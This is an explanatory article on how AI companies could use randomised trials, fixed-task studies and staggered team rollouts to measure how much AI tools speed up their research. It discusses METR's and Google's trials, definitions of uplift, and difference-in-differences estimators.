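# Controlled Comparisons Inside AI Companies for Attributing Research Progress to AI Tools

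## What it takes to credit research progress to AI tools

Companies that train frontier AI models now use those models to write much of their own code and run many of their experiments. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their research goes faster as a result. If they are right, governments and safety researchers have less time to prepare for what each new model can do, because its predecessor speeds up its development. The size of the effect and the way to measure it are both in dispute. One method, taken from medicine and economics, is for a company to give some tasks, researchers or teams earlier or greater access to an AI tool than others, and compare what the two groups get done.

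One reason to run controlled comparisons is that many things change inside an AI company at the same time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Use of Codex, the company's coding agent, had also risen, but OpenAI points out that so had its compute, the processing capacity for running experiments and training models. A researcher with more chips can run more experiments even without an agent. An AI company also hires people, and its researchers learn methods that make later experiments easier to set up.

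Comparing August 2026 with January 2025 therefore shows the combined effect of all these changes. Isolating Codex's contribution would require knowing how many experiments OpenAI would have run in August 2026 with the new chips, staff and methods, but without Codex. Nobody observed this counterfactual, which is what the same people would have done over the same period if only the tool had been different.

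### Two outcomes for every researcher

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who run studies of how AI changes human performance, nearly all of them randomised trials. Such trials rest on the potential-outcomes framework, which statisticians use to describe counterfactuals. Y(1) is what a researcher would produce in a given period with the AI tool, and Y(0) is what the same researcher would produce in that period without it. The tool's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), and the mean of these differences over everyone in the study is the average treatment effect.

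In any given month, a researcher works either with the tool or without it, so nobody can observe both outcomes and measure the tool's effect on that person. The average effect is easier to estimate. The following example has four invented researchers and an observer who knows how many experiments each would finish in a month with the tool and without it.

| Researcher | Y(0), without AI | Y(1), with AI | Effect |
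|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 7 | 10 | 3 |

The tool adds an average of three experiments a month per person. Suppose the company offers it to anyone who wants it. A and B, who already run many experiments and expect to gain, sign up, while C and D carry on as before. The volunteers average 15 experiments a month and the others 5, so the company announces a gain of 10, more than three times the true average. But A and B would have averaged 9 without the tool, so 4 of the 10 come from a difference that already existed. The remaining 6 is a real effect of the tool, but only on A and B, who gain far more than C and D would.

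Suppose instead that the company draws two of the four names from a hat. The possible pairs are AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD, and the differences between the treatment and control groups are 10, 6, 4, 2, 0 and −4, respectively. Their mean is 3, which equals the average treatment effect. The two would be equal whatever numbers were in the table, because each researcher is in the treatment group in half of the possible draws and in the control group in the other half. Strong researchers, and researchers who gain a lot from the tool, have no better chance of getting it than anyone else.

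Any single random draw can still mislead. A company that happened to pick C and D would conclude that the tool reduces its output by four experiments a month. Such accidents become rare only with larger groups. But random assignment does solve OpenAI's difficulty with the growth in compute. If a company buys more chips halfway through a trial and both groups use them alike, output rises in both, and the extra chips don't affect the difference between them.

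The protection covers only the people and tasks that enter the trial. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, concluded from one of its trials with programmers that it was probably missing data on the most active users of AI. The notation also depends on two assumptions. Writing a single Y(0) for researcher C assumes that C's output does not depend on whether A has the tool, and writing a single Y(1) assumes that "the tool" stays the same throughout the trial. Paskov and colleagues found that both are hard to satisfy in studies of AI, since companies update models in the middle of a trial and people in the control group can often reach an AI model anyway. The first assumption looks especially doubtful inside an AI company, where teams share code, chips and results.

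Surveys ask people to estimate the hidden number. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that their output was about four times as large with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as it would have been with no AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. Each respondent compared a month they had lived through with a guess at their own Y(0). Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Such guesses may be unreliable, since in a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any subgroup. METR suspects that they had in mind its earlier findings on the gap between how much AI seems to help and how much it does. If knowing about that gap lowers people's answers, the answers of people who don't know about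 it are probably too high.

### Time saved, researcher uplift and company-wide acceleration

It is also unclear which quantity the fourfold figure measures. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, argues in its response, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that "productivity uplift" could mean several quantities with very different implications. Three of them matter for controlled comparisons.

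Time saved on a task is the narrowest measure. If a bug that used to take four hours now takes one, AI has made that task four times as fast. A researcher who meets one such bug in a 40-hour week saves three hours and could do the old week's work in 37, a gain of about 8%. The gap between the two speedups widens when people take on new work because AI has made it quick. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 its model Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of software errors, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a human four years. Anthropic lists this among the jobs that would not have been done without AI, so the company did not save four years of work. It gained the value of having fewer errors, which may be large or small. METR (2026) calls a job a "Cadillac task" when people do it only because AI has made it quick and its value is much lower than the hours it appears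 to save.

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply what one researcher gets done in a given time, across the whole job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, defines an uplift of X as AI being as useful as having every researcher work X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research similarly asks what X would make the company indifferent between its present AI tools and a staff with no AI who all worked X times as fast. Both distinguish this from having X times as many researchers, which Redwood Research considers much less useful. Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that Anthropic's uplift was about 1.55 at the time of the poll. The gap between that guess and the poll's figure of 4 may partly reflect real disagreement, or respondents may have been thinking of time saved on their current tasks. The published description of the poll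 is not detailed enough to tell.

Company-wide acceleration is how many times faster a company's AI progress is than it would have been without AI tools. It is usually smaller than researcher uplift, because progress also depends on compute, and making researchers faster does not give them more of it.

### How labour and compute combine

Economists relate the last two quantities with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of input into an amount of output. The commonest is the Cobb-Douglas function:

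output = labour^a × compute^(1−a)

The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of labour. Doubling both labour and compute doubles output, but increasing labour alone raises output less than proportionally. Redwood Research takes a to be about 0.55 for AI research, so researchers who work four times as fast with the same compute produce 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as much research. It also assumes that about a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, whose size does not depend on how fast researchers work, and so estimates that AI progress across the company speeds up by a factor of about 1.75. The value of 0.55 is a judgement. Redwood Research also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would change the 2.15 to about 1.5 or 2.6.

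Kwa uses the same function twice, first to estimate researcher uplift from code output and then to estimate research pace from that uplift. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If researchers spent half their time on coding before AI, AI helps with nothing else, and code has an exponent of 0.5, researcher uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Putting that into the formula for labour and compute gives a research pace 1.77 times as fast, and Redwood Research's allowance for training runs would lower it to about 1.5. The gap between the increase in code and the increase in research pace matters because Anthropic uses a doubling of its overall pace of progress as a threshold in its risk assessments.

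All of this assumes that a line of the new code is worth as much as a line of the old. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa estimates an uplift of around 2.5 but accepts that it could be below 2 if AI writes much wordier code or researchers now produce a lot of code of little use. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, gave those doubts more weight and objected to inferring so much from a single metric. A trial could replace this chain of assumptions with a measured researcher uplift, but it would not by itself supply the exponent a, so going from researchers to the whole company would still require a model.

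Cobb-Douglas also fixes how easily one input can replace the other, by setting the elasticity of substitution to exactly 1. This elasticity is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers, so more of one alone adds nothing. At high values, each can largely replace the other. If the elasticity between labour and compute were 0.5, with labour's weight still at 0.55, the researchers who work four times as fast would raise research output by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.15. Even infinitely fast researchers would raise it by a factor of 2.2 at most, because compute would limit their experiments. Cobb-Douglas has no such ceiling. Small differences in elasticity hardly matter while uplift is modest, but they dominate any forecast in which AI does most of the research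 work.

### Ways to divide treatment from control

An AI company can randomize access to its tools in three main ways. It can randomize by task, tossing a coin for each item on a programmer's list to decide whether they may use AI on it. It can randomize by person or team, so that some work with the tool for weeks or months while others work without it or with an older one. Or it can randomize by date in a staggered rollout, where every team eventually gets the tool, but in random order, and the teams still waiting serve as controls.

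The unit of assignment affects which of the three quantities a trial can measure. Assigning AI tools by task measures time saved on tasks. Assigning them by person or team comes closer to measuring researcher uplift, because people who keep a tool for months can rearrange their work around it. No division within a company can directly measure company-wide acceleration, because the company as a whole has no control group.

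AI companies mostly publish staff surveys, counts of code and experiments, and trends over time rather than controlled comparisons. METR had largely the same kinds of evidence to work with in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside review with unusual access. One likely reason is that controlled comparisons take more effort. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics that companies and others could track, including randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI on research tasks. They count staff surveys among the most straightforward for a company to run and say that the trials take significantly more work. Another reason may be secrecy. Only one of the 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed worked at an AI company, despite repeated attempts to recruit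 more, and the interviewers attributed this more to limits on disclosure than to a lack of interest. AI companies may well have run trials that outsiders don't know about.

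## Trials that assign AI access task by task

Much of a programmer's work comes in separate tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, so a trial can randomly allow or forbid AI on each one. The best-known trial of this kind ran from February to June 2025 with 16 open-source programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI.

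That result is now out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) cites data from a follow-up trial as a sign that newer models speed programmers up. But the early trial is still a good guide to the method, and it also measured how badly programmers can misjudge AI's effect on their own speed.

### How METR's early-2025 trial worked

Becker and colleagues recruited people who knew their projects very well. On average, the programmers had contributed to them for five years, and the projects held 1.1 million lines of code. For $150 an hour, each programmer drew up a list of real work, in pieces of up to about two hours. Every item then went through the same steps:

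1. The programmer forecast how long the task would take with AI and without it.
2. A simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI.
3. The programmer did the task, usually while recording their screen, and submitted the code to the project, where another contributor typically reviewed it.
4. The programmer reported the time spent, including any changes made after the review.

When a coin flip assigned a task to the AI-allowed group, programmers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI model. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without it, at an average of two hours each.

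Programmers mostly followed their assignments, but in the screen recordings that Becker and colleagues checked, they did not use AI in about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, and they broke the ban in 3 of 54 recordings. The 19% is therefore an intention-to-treat effect, meaning the difference between groups as assigned, whether or not people followed the assignment.

Counts of code or of finished pieces of work can rise without anyone getting more done, for example if people split one job into three. In this trial, the programmers had defined each task before the coin toss, so only the time it took remained to be measured. The forecasts also came before the toss, so knowing the assignment could not influence them, and they could be used to measure each task's difficulty.

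### Estimating the change in time

The quantity of interest is the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time with AI disallowed, minus 1. Becker and colleagues estimated it with a regression on the logarithm of time that also took account of difficulty. In its simplest form, such a regression is

log(Tᵢ) = α + β·AIᵢ + γ·log(Fᵢ) + εᵢ

Here Tᵢ is the time task i took, AIᵢ is 1 if AI was allowed by coin flip and 0 if it was not, Fᵢ is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI, and εᵢ is the variation the other terms don't explain. Logarithms suit an effect that changes task time by the same percentage whether a task takes ten minutes or five hours, and they keep a few very long tasks from dominating the result. The proportional change in time is exp(β) − 1, so a β of 0.174 means tasks take 19% longer with AI allowed.

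In this invented example, AI makes every task take 20% longer. Programmer P forecasts task times accurately. Programmer Q is overconfident and, even without AI, takes 1.5 times as long as forecast.

| Programmer | Forecast without AI (minutes) | AI allowed? | Actual time (minutes) | Actual ÷ forecast | Log of that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | Yes | 72 | 1.2 | 0.182 |
| P | 30 | No | 30 | 1.0 | 0 |
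| Q | 120 | Yes | 216 | 1.8 | 0.588 |
| Q | 80 | No | 120 | 1.5 | 0.405 |

If γ is 1, β is the average of the last column for the tasks with AI minus its average for the tasks without, which is 0.385 − 0.203 = 0.182. Since exp(0.182) is 1.20, the estimator recovers the true slowdown of 20%. Comparing average times, 144 minutes with AI and 75 without, would suggest that AI nearly doubles the time, because the coin flips happened to assign AI to the longer tasks. METR's trial had a milder version of this problem. Average times were 34% longer with AI, but the tasks with AI were also slightly harder by the programmers' forecasts, and the regression brought the estimate down to 19%.

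The example also shows why it helps to randomise within a person. Q's overconfidence raises both of Q's ratios by half, so it cancels out whichever of Q's tasks gets AI. It would not cancel out if the coin assigned whole people instead. If P used AI on both tasks and Q on neither, P's ratios would be 1.2 and Q's 1.5, and AI would seem to shorten tasks by 20%. If Q used AI and P did not, Q's ratios would be 1.8 and P's 1.0, and AI would seem to lengthen tasks by 80%. The true effect is the same in every case. Differences in skill, experience and typing speed also cancel out when each person works under both conditions. A trial that assigns people has to average these differences out, which takes many more people.

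The forecasts also improved precision. Their correlation with actual times was about 0.6, so they accounted for over a third of the variation in those times. If the correlation is as strong between the logarithms of forecast and actual times, adjusting for the forecasts reduces the uncertainty in the result about as much as running 50% more tasks would.

The trial had 16 participants, and METR gives the confidence interval for its result as 2% to 39% longer with AI. This is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, so the slowdown could be small or large, but a speedup would not fit the data easily. The interval is less informative about programmers in general, because more tasks from the same 16 people would have narrowed it without showing whether others respond to AI the same way.

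Randomising tasks within a person also assumes that one task does not affect another. Programmers chose the order of their tasks after the random assignment and sometimes worked on several at once. Someone who leaves the tasks without AI until last may do them more slowly because they are tired, or faster because they have just worked on related code. Becker and colleagues could not tell whether the order had affected the result.

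### What programmers believed about their speed

Before each task, the programmers expected AI to shorten the work by 24% on average. After finishing all their tasks, they estimated that it had shortened the work by 20%. By that estimate, a task that would have needed an hour without AI took 48 minutes with it, but the actual time was about 71 minutes.

Experts who only read a description of the trial made less accurate predictions. The 34 economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%, although they could earn more for accurate answers.

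The programmers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how much difference AI made. That is much harder to learn from experience because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. The screen recordings also suggest a reason why AI might feel faster than it is. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it or doing nothing visible. Some of them said that working with AI took less effort, which may well have made the time feel shorter.

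Researchers can't use the gap measured in the trial to correct staff surveys such as Anthropic's. It comes from 16 people using tools much weaker than those of 2026, and the size of the error may have changed since.

### Why the programmers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Programmers were too optimistic about AI, and so presumably used it where it did not help. They knew their projects so well that AI could add little, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. The projects were big and complex, and much of what contributors needed to know about them was not written down. Finally, the models were unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions, most reported making major changes to the code they accepted, and they spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output.

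The evidence went against six other explanations. One was that programmers had lost time getting used to Cursor, but those who used a similar editor with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI. The evidence on the remaining ten was mixed or missing. For example, heavy users of AI may have been less likely to sign up. Programmers also wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so they may have spent some of the extra time doing more than the task required. Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any one of these findings, because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

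Among the five supported explanations, progress in AI has most clearly weakened the one about unreliable models. The others depend on the setting, and some parts of AI research look quite different from a ten-year-old open-source project. A researcher testing a new idea, for example, often starts with a short script that is new to everyone. Becker and colleagues thought their result was compatible with a large speedup on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The 19% figure would therefore be a poor guide to research at an AI company even if the models had not improved.

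### Google's trial on a fixed task

Google, which trains frontier models, is one of the few AI companies to have published a trial that randomised its own staff's access to AI tools. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, recruited 96 full-time software engineers from across Google in the summer of 2024. The trial covered ordinary software work, not AI research.

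All 96 engineers got the same task. They started from ten files with 474 lines of unfamiliar code and had to add a service that would log messages from a fake product to Google's internal storage. This included writing new code, editing old code, and updating the build and test files. The task counted as complete when all the tests passed. Everyone received training in three AI features of Google's code editor. One completed code as the engineer typed, another adapted pasted code to its new location, and the third changed code in response to a written request. Half of the engineers were then randomly assigned to switch these features on, and the other half to switch them off.

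Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for those without it. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison of log times (p = 0.038), but not after Paradis and colleagues adjusted for the engineers' seniority, daily hours of coding and how widely they already used AI (p = 0.086). The adjusted estimate was about 21% less time with AI (β = −0.24), with a 95% interval from about 40% less to 3% more (β from −0.51 to 0.03).

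In the trial by Paradis and colleagues, random assignment happened to put a larger share of heavy coders in the group with AI. Of the engineers with AI, 44% coded for at least five hours a day, against 28% of those without it, and such engineers finished the task in about 32% less time than the others. The estimate was 26% when Paradis and colleagues adjusted only for familiarity with the programming language and the subject, and 21% with the fuller adjustment. The imbalance in coding hours is large enough to explain nearly all of that difference. In METR's trial, which assigned AI access task by task, the heavy coders would have worked under both conditions.

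Partly for this reason, and partly because each engineer contributed only one task, Google's trial had a wider interval than METR's despite having six times as many people. The result suggests that the tools of 2024 saved some time on this kind of task, but it is consistent with either a large saving or almost none. Engineers in the control group also had to switch off features that were normally available to them. Paradis and colleagues acknowledge a risk of bias because they were evaluating their own company's tools.

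Google's trial found that AI sped programmers up in 2024, and METR's found that it slowed them down in 2025, but the trials differed too much to show that AI's effect changed between those years. Google's engineers worked on code that was new to them and had tests that showed when they had finished, while METR's programmers worked on code they had known for years and had to satisfy a reviewer.

### METR's pilot with two AI models

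METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) applies the fixed-task design to work closer to that of an AI company. It describes a pilot in which every participant tried to speed up the same fine-tuning script. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. The task is narrow, but it is real AI research engineering because a faster script lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

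METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active human time. The work had no natural end point, because a script can nearly always run a little faster, so METR measured how long people with Fable 5 took to match the performance that people with Opus 4.6 had reached after eight hours. They took about 4.4 hours, which is a speedup of 1.8 (8 / 4.4), or 45% less time.

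The control condition here is an active comparator, an older AI model instead of no AI. Participants don't have to give up AI, and the comparison matches a decision that AI companies face when a new model is ready for internal use. However, the 1.8 figure covers only the step from one model to the next, not how much faster researchers work with either model than without AI.

When progress slows towards the end of a task, a small difference in results can also correspond to a large difference in the time taken to reach a fixed level. For example, people with the older model might cut a script's runtime from 60 minutes to 32 in the first four hours and to 30 by the eighth, while people with the newer model reach 30 minutes after four hours. By METR's measure, the second group is twice as fast, though at the four-hour mark its script runs only two minutes faster than the first group's. Both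 descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the company cares more about researchers' hours or the quality of the script.

The measured speedup also depends on whether a trial counts active human time or elapsed time. If a model can work alone for an hour while its user does something else, counting only active time will give a larger speedup. That is reasonable for measuring researcher uplift, since the user can spend the hour on other work, but it can overstate how much sooner the result arrives.

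METR presents the exercise as a pilot of a method. It published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its research posts and does not necessarily reflect the views of the whole organisation. Because the pilot covers a single task, adding participants would not have shown whether Fable 5 has the same advantage in other tasks, such as finding out why a training run has failed.

### Self-chosen tasks and fixed tasks

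A trial that uses people's own tasks samples their real work, including its messy history and demanding reviewers. Fixed tasks usually leave some of this out. Paradis and colleagues adapted their fixed task from an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, which had reported a 56% speedup on building a simple web server. Becker and colleagues objected that the earlier task was unlike most software work and probably resembled much of the model's training data. Google's engineers made the task more realistic, but it still had to fit into an afternoon.

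The script in METR's pilot raises a similar worry. A computer can measure a runtime exactly, so people and AI models get quick, clear feedback on every change. AI companies can also train their models on such work more easily than on work that needs human judgement. A trial that includes only tasks with a clear score may well find a larger effect than AI tools have on the rest of researchers' work.

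Fixed tasks have advantages, though. Everyone does the same task, so the trial does not need forecasts to correct for differences in difficulty. Participants cannot withhold tasks they would hate to do without AI, which METR found programmers doing in its late-2025 follow-up, and AI cannot change what the task is. A company could also give the same task to new participants each time it has a new model and compare the results, at least until the task became too easy or its solution appeared in training data.

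The main drawback is lower precision. Nobody can do the same task twice as if for the first time, so a trial with one fixed task has to assign people, and differences between them again add noise to the results. A set of fixed tasks would solve much of this problem. With four day-long tasks, for instance, every participant could do two with the new model and two with the old one, in random order, with the tasks assigned to each model varying from person to person. Each participant would then serve as their own control, as in METR's early-2025 trial, and all would face the same tasks. Such a trial would take four days of each researcher's time, which is a lot at an AI company but not unreasonable.

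### What the timed tasks leave out

Coding is only a part of research, and Kwa offers a formula for how much a speedup in that part is worth:

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is researcher uplift, and g is the speedup per hour of coding. Here β is the share of time spent on coding before the speedup, and is unrelated to the β in the regression. σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and everything else. The formula assumes that researchers divide their time optimally between the two.

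Suppose that METR's 1.8x speedup applied to all of a researcher's coding, and that coding took up half of the week with the older model. If code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions (σ = 0), uplift from the new model is 1.29. It is 1.34 if σ is 1, and 1.4 if σ is 2, where extra code can make up for less of the other work. These results are close together, but with a tenfold speedup in coding, the same three assumptions give 1.8, 3.2 and 5.5. Kwa does not know which value of σ is right for AI research and tests a range. As AI gets better at coding, then, researcher uplift will be harder to infer from time saved on coding tasks, even if that time is measured perfectly.

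Choosing what to work on falls outside the timed tasks. In Google's trial and METR's pilot, the organisers chose the problem. In METR's early-2025 trial, the programmers chose their own tasks, but before they knew whether they could use AI. None of these trials would record the month a researcher might save by dropping a hopeless experiment on an AI model's advice, or lose by pursuing one that the model made look promising.

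The trials also mostly leave out coordination. METR's early-2025 trial counted the time that programmers spent responding to reviews, but not the reviewers' own time. A tool that produces code quickly but leaves mistakes for a colleague to find would look better in such a trial than it is. Google's trial stopped timing before any colleague had to read the code. None of the three trials included meetings, handovers or agreeing on priorities.

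Waiting for experiments to run also limits how much AI speeds up research. A researcher may spend two days preparing an experiment and three days waiting for the chips to finish it. If AI makes the preparation 1.8 times as fast, the whole cycle shrinks from 5 days to about 4.1, so results arrive only 1.2 times as fast. The researcher can work on other projects during the three days, but those need chips too, and colleagues with the same AI tools will be competing for them.

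## Rolling AI tools out to research teams in stages

A trial that gives an AI tool to a whole research team can capture much of what timed tasks miss. The team's output over several months reflects the hours its members spend reviewing each other's code, the experiments they decide not to run and the habits they change once everyone has the tool. Giving the tool to only some members would make the comparison less clear, because it would affect the others too. If one member uses a coding agent to write a script that everyone then uses, the members without the agent also get faster, and they may lose time reviewing the extra code. Crediting research to individuals is also hard, since several people usually contribute to an experiment or a finding.

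Comparing teams also suits the way companies introduce tools. A new tool needs training sessions, security checks and chips to run it, so some teams often have to wait. A company can use these staggered starts as a trial by recording every team's output before and after each start date. The main drawback is less precise results, because a company has far fewer teams than people or tasks.

### The change in one team minus the change in another

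Suppose a company gives a coding agent to one team in April while a second team goes without. The table shows how many experiments each team completes in March and in June.

| | March | June | Change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team with the agent | 10 | 16 | +6 | 1.60 |
| Team without it | 12 | 15 | +3 | 1.25 |

The June figures alone suggest a gain of one experiment a month, but the team with the agent started two behind. That team improved by six, but the other team also improved by three, perhaps because the company bought more chips. Difference-in-differences is the treated group's change minus the untreated group's change over the same period, here 6 − 3 = 3. The subtraction removes any constant difference between the teams and any change that adds the same amount to both.

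Researcher uplift is a ratio, so the company may prefer to divide, which gives 1.6 / 1.25 = 1.28, a gain of 28%. Subtraction assumes that without the agent the first team would also have gained three experiments and reached 13, while division assumes that its output would have grown by 25%, to 12.5. The actual output of 16 is 23% above 13 and 28% above 12.5.

Either calculation relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that without the tool, the treated group's average outcome would have changed by as much as the untreated group's did. In the notation of potential outcomes,

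E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | treated] = E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | untreated]

where E stands for the average and Y(0) is again output without the tool. The groups may start at different levels. But the treated group's Y_after(0) is a counterfactual, so nobody can verify the equation. Analysts usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier periods. This is useful but not conclusive, because two teams that grew alike all winter can still diverge in spring, for instance if one of them starts preparing a large training run.

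Whether the assumption holds also depends on the scale of measurement. If it holds for the number of experiments, both teams would have gained three without the agent. If it holds for the logarithm of that number, both would have grown by 25%. Both can't be true for teams that start at 10 and 12. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, proved that parallel trends holds on every scale in essentially two cases, or a mixture of them. In the first, assignment is as good as random, so both groups have the same distribution of untreated outcomes in each period. In the second, the distribution of untreated outcomes doesn't change over time in either group.

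Roth and Sant'Anna also offer a test of whether parallel trends holds on every scale. If it does, it must hold for the share of people at each level of the outcome. They applied the test to US wages in states that did and did not raise their minimum wage. For 2007 to 2015, the assumption implied that a negative share of people would have earned certain wages of roughly $5 to $7 an hour, which is impossible. They found no such contradiction for 2010 to 2015, though passing the test does not prove the assumption.

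An AI company that keeps adding chips and staff can hardly expect output without the AI tool to stay the same, so random assignment is the more realistic option. Without random assignment, the estimated effect may even change sign depending on whether the company compares absolute or proportional changes. Suppose a team with the agent goes from 10 experiments to 18, while a larger team without it goes from 20 to 32. The agent seems to reduce output by four experiments if the company compares absolute changes (8 − 12), but to raise it by 12.5% if it compares proportional changes (1.8 / 1.6).

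Random assignment makes groups alike only on average over the possible draws. With just one team in each group, the company would have to choose between 23% and 28% even if it assigned the tool by coin toss. Not randomizing is worse, because the first team to get a new tool is often likely to be the one that asked for it or the one whose work is growing fastest. Parallel trends may then fail on any scale.

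Difference-in-differences also assumes that the tool has no effect before it arrives. If the first team knows in March that it will get the agent in April, it may put off its coding until then. That would lower the team's March output and make the agent's effect look larger than it was.

### How the usual regression fails when teams start at different dates

For rollouts with several start dates, the standard method has been a two-way fixed-effects regression:

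Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + δ·Dᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the output of team i in period t. αᵢ absorbs lasting differences between teams, and λₜ absorbs changes that affect all teams. Dᵢₜ is 1 once team i has the tool and 0 before that, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained variation. δ is a single number for the tool's effect. It equals the difference-in-differences when there are two groups and two periods, but it can be badly wrong when start dates are staggered, even if the parallel trends assumption holds.

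For example, suppose we measure two teams' output as the number of experiments each runs per month above its starting level, and that without AI both would stay at 0.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team (AI from period 2) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Late team (AI from period 3) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The tool's effects are 2 and 6 for the early team and 2 for the late team. They average 3.33, but the regression gives a δ of 0.

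Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, explained why this happens. The regression's δ is a weighted average of all the comparisons between two groups over two spans of time. The example has two such comparisons. Between periods 1 and 2, the early team gains 2 while the late team, still without AI, gains nothing, so the difference is +2. Between periods 2 and 3, the late team gets the tool and gains 2 while the early team, which already has it, gains 4, so the difference is −2. The two comparisons have equal weight, so δ is 0.

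Only the first comparison is sound. The second treats the early team's gain of 4 as the change that the late team would have seen without AI, although AI caused that gain. Expressed in terms of the three effects, the estimate is

δ = 1 × 2 − ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 0

so the largest effect in the trial counts against the tool. If the early team had reached 8 in period 3 instead of 6, the regression would return −1, even though the tool would have helped more.

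The problem disappears if each effect stays constant after the start date. If the early team had stayed at 2 in period 3, both comparisons would give +2. But the effect of AI tools on a research team is unlikely to stay constant, because people learn what to delegate and the models improve. Randomizing the start dates would not fix the regression either. The two teams in the example respond to AI in the same way and differ only in when they start, so the regression would give the same wrong answer whichever team went first.

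### Using only the teams still waiting as controls

Goodman-Bacon's decomposition helps diagnose the problem by listing every two-group comparison with its weight, so an analyst can see how much of an estimate comes from using already treated teams as controls. Goodman-Bacon (2019) points out in *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing* that every unit belongs to the control group in some comparison. The weights depend on group sizes and start dates, not on whether a comparison is sound.

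Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid the bad comparisons altogether. They sort units into groups by start date and define a separate effect for each group in each period:

ATT(g, t) = E[Yₜ(g) − Yₜ(0) | G = g]

ATT is the average treatment effect on the treated, G is the period in which a team starts, Yₜ(g) is its output in period t if it starts in period g, and Yₜ(0) is its output in period t if it never starts. An analyst estimates the effect by taking the group's change in output since the period just before it started and subtracting the change over the same time among teams that have not started yet.

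In the two-team example, ATT(2, 2) is (2 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 2. The method can't estimate effects in period 3, because by then both teams have the tool. If a third team waits until period 4 and stays at 0 until then, ATT(2, 3) is 6 and ATT(3, 3) is 2, so the method recovers all three effects and their average of 3.33. Grouping the effects by time since the start date gives an average of 2 in a team's first period with the tool and 6 in its second. This is more useful to an AI company than a single average because it suggests that the gains are still growing. The later figures come from fewer teams, though, and here the second-period figure comes from only one.

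This method still requires parallel trends, and the way to secure them is to draw the teams' start dates at random. Medical researchers call this design a stepped-wedge trial when every unit eventually gets the treatment. It appeals to AI companies because no team has to go without the tool permanently. The company decides how many teams start each month and picks those teams at random.

Random dates also allow more precise estimates than difference-in-differences provides. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, begin with two groups and estimators of the form

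(treated − untreated, after) − w × (treated − untreated, before)

Difference-in-differences subtracts the whole starting difference between the teams (w = 1), while a simple comparison of final output subtracts none of it (w = 0). For the teams that went from 10 to 16 and from 12 to 15, the estimate is 1 + 2w, which ranges from 1 to 3. If the company assigned the teams at random, the starting difference of −2 is due to chance, and such differences average out to zero over many random assignments. The estimator is therefore right on average for every w, and the best w is the one that makes the estimate least noisy. It is close to 1 when a team's earlier output predicts its later output well, and close to 0 when output varies unpredictably from month to month. Roth and Sant'Anna estimate the best weights from the data and extend the method to many start dates.

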